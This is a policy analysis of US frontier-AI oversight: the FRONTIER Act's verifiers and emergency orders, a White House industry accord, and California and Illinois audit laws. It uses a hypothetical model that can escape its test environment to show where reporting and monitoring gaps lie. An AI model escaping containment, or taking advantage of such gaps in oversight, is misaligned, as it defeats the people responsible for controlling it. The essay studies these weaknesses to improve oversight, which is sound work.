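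A developer that missed a deadline or refused access would face a fine of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. But a developer that replied on time could reject every recommendation without being fined. The bill does not clearly give anyone the power to make a developer fix a weakness that is serious but not urgent, so in those cases the developer's view would prevail over its verifier's.

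The legal mandate becomes the main mechanism only in an emergency. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's training, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would take effect as soon as officials served it on the developer and would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, so the Secretary could stop the work for up to 135 days before needing a new written finding to renew the order. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. Unless the order said otherwise, it would also cover modified copies of the model, including retrained ones.

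The bill also restrains the government. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence for the order. No other federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. These limits would protect developers from arbitrary treatment, but they would leave no other federal means of restricting a model on those grounds if the Secretary were slow or unwilling to act.

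IVOs would instead risk losing their licences. The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if the IVO misled officials about its plan, seriously departed from the plan, lost its independence, used obsolete methods or failed in its duties under the Act. An IVO could keep its licence after a model it had verified fell short if it had warned of the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. This would encourage IVOs to give honest warnings, but also to give too many. A report with 200 recommendations would protect the IVO's licence but make it hard for officials to find the few that matter.

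### A bill that is about to lapse

The U.S. House of Representatives sent the bill to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. By then the sponsors were no longer working from the same text. *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that on 19 November Lori Trahan, the bill's leading Democratic sponsor, outlined changes that would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. If Congress adopted these changes, the legal mandate would be the main mechanism in ordinary cases as well as emergencies.

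*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The roundup adds that the new version would require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.

Any bill that has not become law when the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs. Democrats will control both houses, but their 56 senators are four short of the 60 votes usually needed to end debate, and they are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports interest in frontier safety bills in both parties, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government.

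### The White House accord

President Trump prefers that AI companies police themselves. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his administration's new name for AI) with leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors make sure the company fixes any problems.

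The accord creates no legal duty, although Trump called it morally binding. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) calls for the outsider to assess whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides how they are intended to operate. A developer that designed a weak alarm could therefore receive a good report because the alarm worked as designed.

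Officials and the companies met on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA (2026), each company agreed to form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December, and committed to minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by that date. An auditor hired on schedule could therefore start work a month before the controls it is supposed to check are in place. It might give useful advice on their design, but it would then have to audit controls it had helped design.

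Neither the accord's published commitments nor CNA's account of the meeting names an auditor or sets terms for access, payment or publication. The accord calls for an "auditor or evaluator", so Anthropic could perhaps count METR, and OpenAI could count one of its embedded assessors. Another signatory could hire a consultancy, give it much less access and still claim to have met the commitment.

A major advantage of the accord is speed. It gave the companies about three months to find an auditor, while Illinois will not require one until 2028. The accord may also lead to legislation. Its text acknowledges that laws could eventually require the same steps, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that a new federal task force must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation on 4 October. Its report is therefore due by the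 start of February, just after the deadline for the companies' controls.

Falsely claiming to have kept the promise may already be illegal in some places. A company that said it had effective controls to stop models from escaping, knowing it had none, could break California's ban on false safety statements, even though the accord itself is not binding.

### One finding under four schemes

A model escaping a closed test environment is a realistic case for comparing the schemes. Erin Houchin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, mentioned a recent escape and said such incidents should not "stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, press release, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

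Suppose that on 1 March 2028 an outside auditor finds that a model with two months of training left can leave its test environment and reach the internet. Nobody has seen it do so outside the auditor's test. The developer is large enough for every scheme to cover it, has voluntarily hired an IVO in California, and wants to finish training on time. Suppose also that Congress passed the FRONTIER Act as introduced. The table shows how each scheme would apply if it were the only one.

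| Scheme | Who outside the company learns of it | When | Who can stop the training | What a silent auditor risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nobody, unless the company or auditor tells them | No deadline | The company | Its reputation |
| California | The Office of Emergency Services, if this counts as a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | The company | Possibly its state designation |
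| Illinois | The Attorney General and the public, who get a redacted audit report | Within 30 days of the developer receiving the yearly report | The company | Mainly its reputation |
| FRONTIER Act, if the IVO finds it | The Under Secretary, and the Secretary of Commerce if the danger is imminent | Between 72 hours and six months, depending on the IVO's judgement | The company or the Secretary | Its federal licence |

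Under the accord, the auditor would report to the board's committee, which could stop the training the same day or decide that the release date mattered more. An auditor that disagreed could resign, but a confidentiality agreement might prevent it from explaining why.

California's 15-day deadline probably wouldn't apply, because the model has harmed nobody and most of the law's incident categories require harm. If the developer had promised in its framework to keep models contained, the Attorney General could seek a fine for breaking that promise, but someone would first have to report the breach. The auditor works for the company under a voluntary arrangement. The state's criteria for IVOs would determine whether the auditor would lose its state designation for staying silent.

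In Illinois the finding should eventually reach the state if it shows that the developer broke its framework. If the auditor delivers its yearly report on 31 December and the developer publishes it on the last permitted day, 30 January 2029, the Attorney General would learn of the problem eleven months after the auditor did and nine months after the training ended. The Attorney General could then seek a penalty. If the framework did not mention containment, the auditor could leave the finding out, since its job is to check compliance. Illinois also requires incident reports, but those come from the developer.

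Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO that decided the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary within 72 hours. If the finding only overturned an earlier favourable report, the IVO would have seven days to tell the Under Secretary. Any other finding could wait for the next six-monthly report, by which time the training might be over.

The IVO has a lot of discretion here, because a model that can reach the internet might or might not pose a catastrophic risk as the bill defines it. The 72 hours also start when the IVO decides that the danger is imminent, not when it sees the evidence. An IVO could deliberate for four weeks, while half of the remaining training was completed, and still meet the deadline. The European rule for PIP's certifier had a similar weakness. Congress could fix the bill's deadline by starting the 72 hours when the IVO first has evidence of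 a possible escape.

The result would also depend on which checker noticed the problem. If the yearly auditor found it, the bill wouldn't require the auditor to report it before the yearly report, so the government might learn no sooner than in Illinois. The developer itself would have to report a "loss of control" within 72 hours, and unlike California's law, the bill doesn't require that anybody was hurt. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so a developer could argue that it hadn't lost control of a model that had never left.

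Even then, the public would see only a little more of what happens behind Houchin's closed doors. The developer's incident report would be confidential, and the government would publish only anonymous totals once a year. An IVO's urgent reports would also stay private. The public might first read about the escape in a redacted version of the next six-monthly report, up to seven months later.

An IVO that knew and kept quiet would have broken the bill's ban on knowingly omitting important information. The bill sets no fine for this, so the IVO's main risk is losing its licence. As with false passes, that threat works only if officials are likely enough to catch the omission. The IVO would have to keep the materials behind each report for at least five years, which would help an investigator show later what it had known.

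### Where the parts support one another

Audits give a regulator evidence it could hardly gather alone. In the earlier example, California's maximum fine of $1 million did not deter a developer that gained $50 million by skipping a month of promised tests. The FRONTIER Act's maximum is also $1 million, but it applies to each day of a violation. If an auditor discovered the omission after 180 days, and a court agreed that the violation had continued throughout, the developer could owe up to $180 million. The developer has a reason to care about the audit because it could lead to this fine, and the audit makes the fine likely enough to matter. State attorneys general who had signed up to receive the reports could also sue for the federal penalty, even if the federal government chose not to.

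Mandates in turn create work for auditors. If six developers qualified as very large, the FRONTIER Act would produce six audits and at least twelve IVO reports a year. That total of at least 18 is roughly four times as many as METR has been publishing each year. Knowing there will be that much demand could persuade donors and investors to fund new organisations, as Hadfield and Clark expect.

But the duty to retain an IVO would begin only a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for a client. This delay is sensible, because developers can't hire auditors who don't yet exist. It also means the Under Secretary could prevent the duty from ever starting by licensing nobody, without any vote in Congress. The bill would at least require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on how many IVOs there were, whether they could meet demand and how independent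 they were.

Peer standards can supply detail that a statute lacks. Under the bill, a framework must explain how the developer uses "widely-accepted" industry practices, and the yearly auditor must follow generally accepted methods, but frontier AI has few of either. The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to write standards and best practices. If they agreed to allow no training environment a route to the internet, and to test this every week, an auditor would have a definite rule to check.

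If the companies agreed on "reasonable monitoring" instead, they would have written themselves an easy test that federal law might then treat as accepted practice. The Under Secretary could prevent this, since the bill requires him or her to set minimum requirements for frameworks. But the bill doesn't clearly set a fine for breaking them, and the next version should.

Companies are already influencing the law more directly. Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws, and the journalist Rebecca Kern told Broadband Breakfast that federal legislation modelled on those laws would therefore meet less industry resistance. The FRONTIER Act includes a yearly audit that closely resembles the one in Illinois, but its IVOs go considerably further than anything in the state laws, which suggests that legislators can add to a text the industry has accepted.

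### Where they get in one another's way

Certification can make lawsuits a weaker check on developers. Ball's liability shield, for example, would let a lenient certifier protect a developer from the lawsuits that might have exposed the certifier's mistake. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by giving developers no such protection. A jury could still find a developer negligent after a favourable IVO report, and an unfavourable report might help victims in court.

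The bill protects the IVO instead, because victims would have to prove wilful misconduct, and an IVO that had met its legal obligations could not be guilty of that. Without this protection, a non-profit with a budget of a few million dollars might refuse the work, since it could not insure itself against $1 billion in damage. But the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent over the PIP implants, and under this bill an equally careless verifier would owe its victims nothing. Congress could instead cap an IVO's liability at an amount it can insure, which would keep some pressure on IVOs to be careful without deterring every applicant.

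Federal and state mandates can also conflict. The bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. States could still apply general laws, such as those on negligence and consumer protection. California's credential for auditors would probably survive because it imposes legal duties on auditors, not developers.

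Trahan's November revisions would reverse this by letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA, which represents technology companies, wants a single national standard. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. That figure helps little in judging a few audits of frontier developers, because it covers every kind of AI law and depends on CCIA's assumptions about productivity.

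CCIA's argument about the shortage of auditors is stronger. If both laws applied, a developer might need separate audits of the same framework under Illinois and federal law. States could avoid this duplication by accepting the federal report when it covers what they require. Overriding state laws completely would do more harm, because a mistake in the federal law would then apply everywhere, and states could no longer try out rules for Congress to copy, as Illinois did with its yearly audit.

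The most dangerous problem is that several parties may each know part of what is happening without any of them acting. In the case of the escaping model, these could be the company's engineers, its internal control team, the yearly auditor, the IVO, the board's committee and the Under Secretary. The auditor might leave containment to the IVO, while the IVO relies on the auditor's finding that the developer followed its rules. Information about the 737 MAX reached the Federal Aviation Administration in similar fragments.

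The FRONTIER Act sets deadlines for the developer and the IVO, but none for the Secretary of Commerce to decide how to respond to an IVO's warning. The Secretary does face deadlines when a developer under an order wants to resume work, with 30 days to rule on a request for a hearing and 14 days to rule on a request to lift the order. Congress could require a written decision on every warning within, say, five days, with reasons and a copy to the committees that oversee the department.
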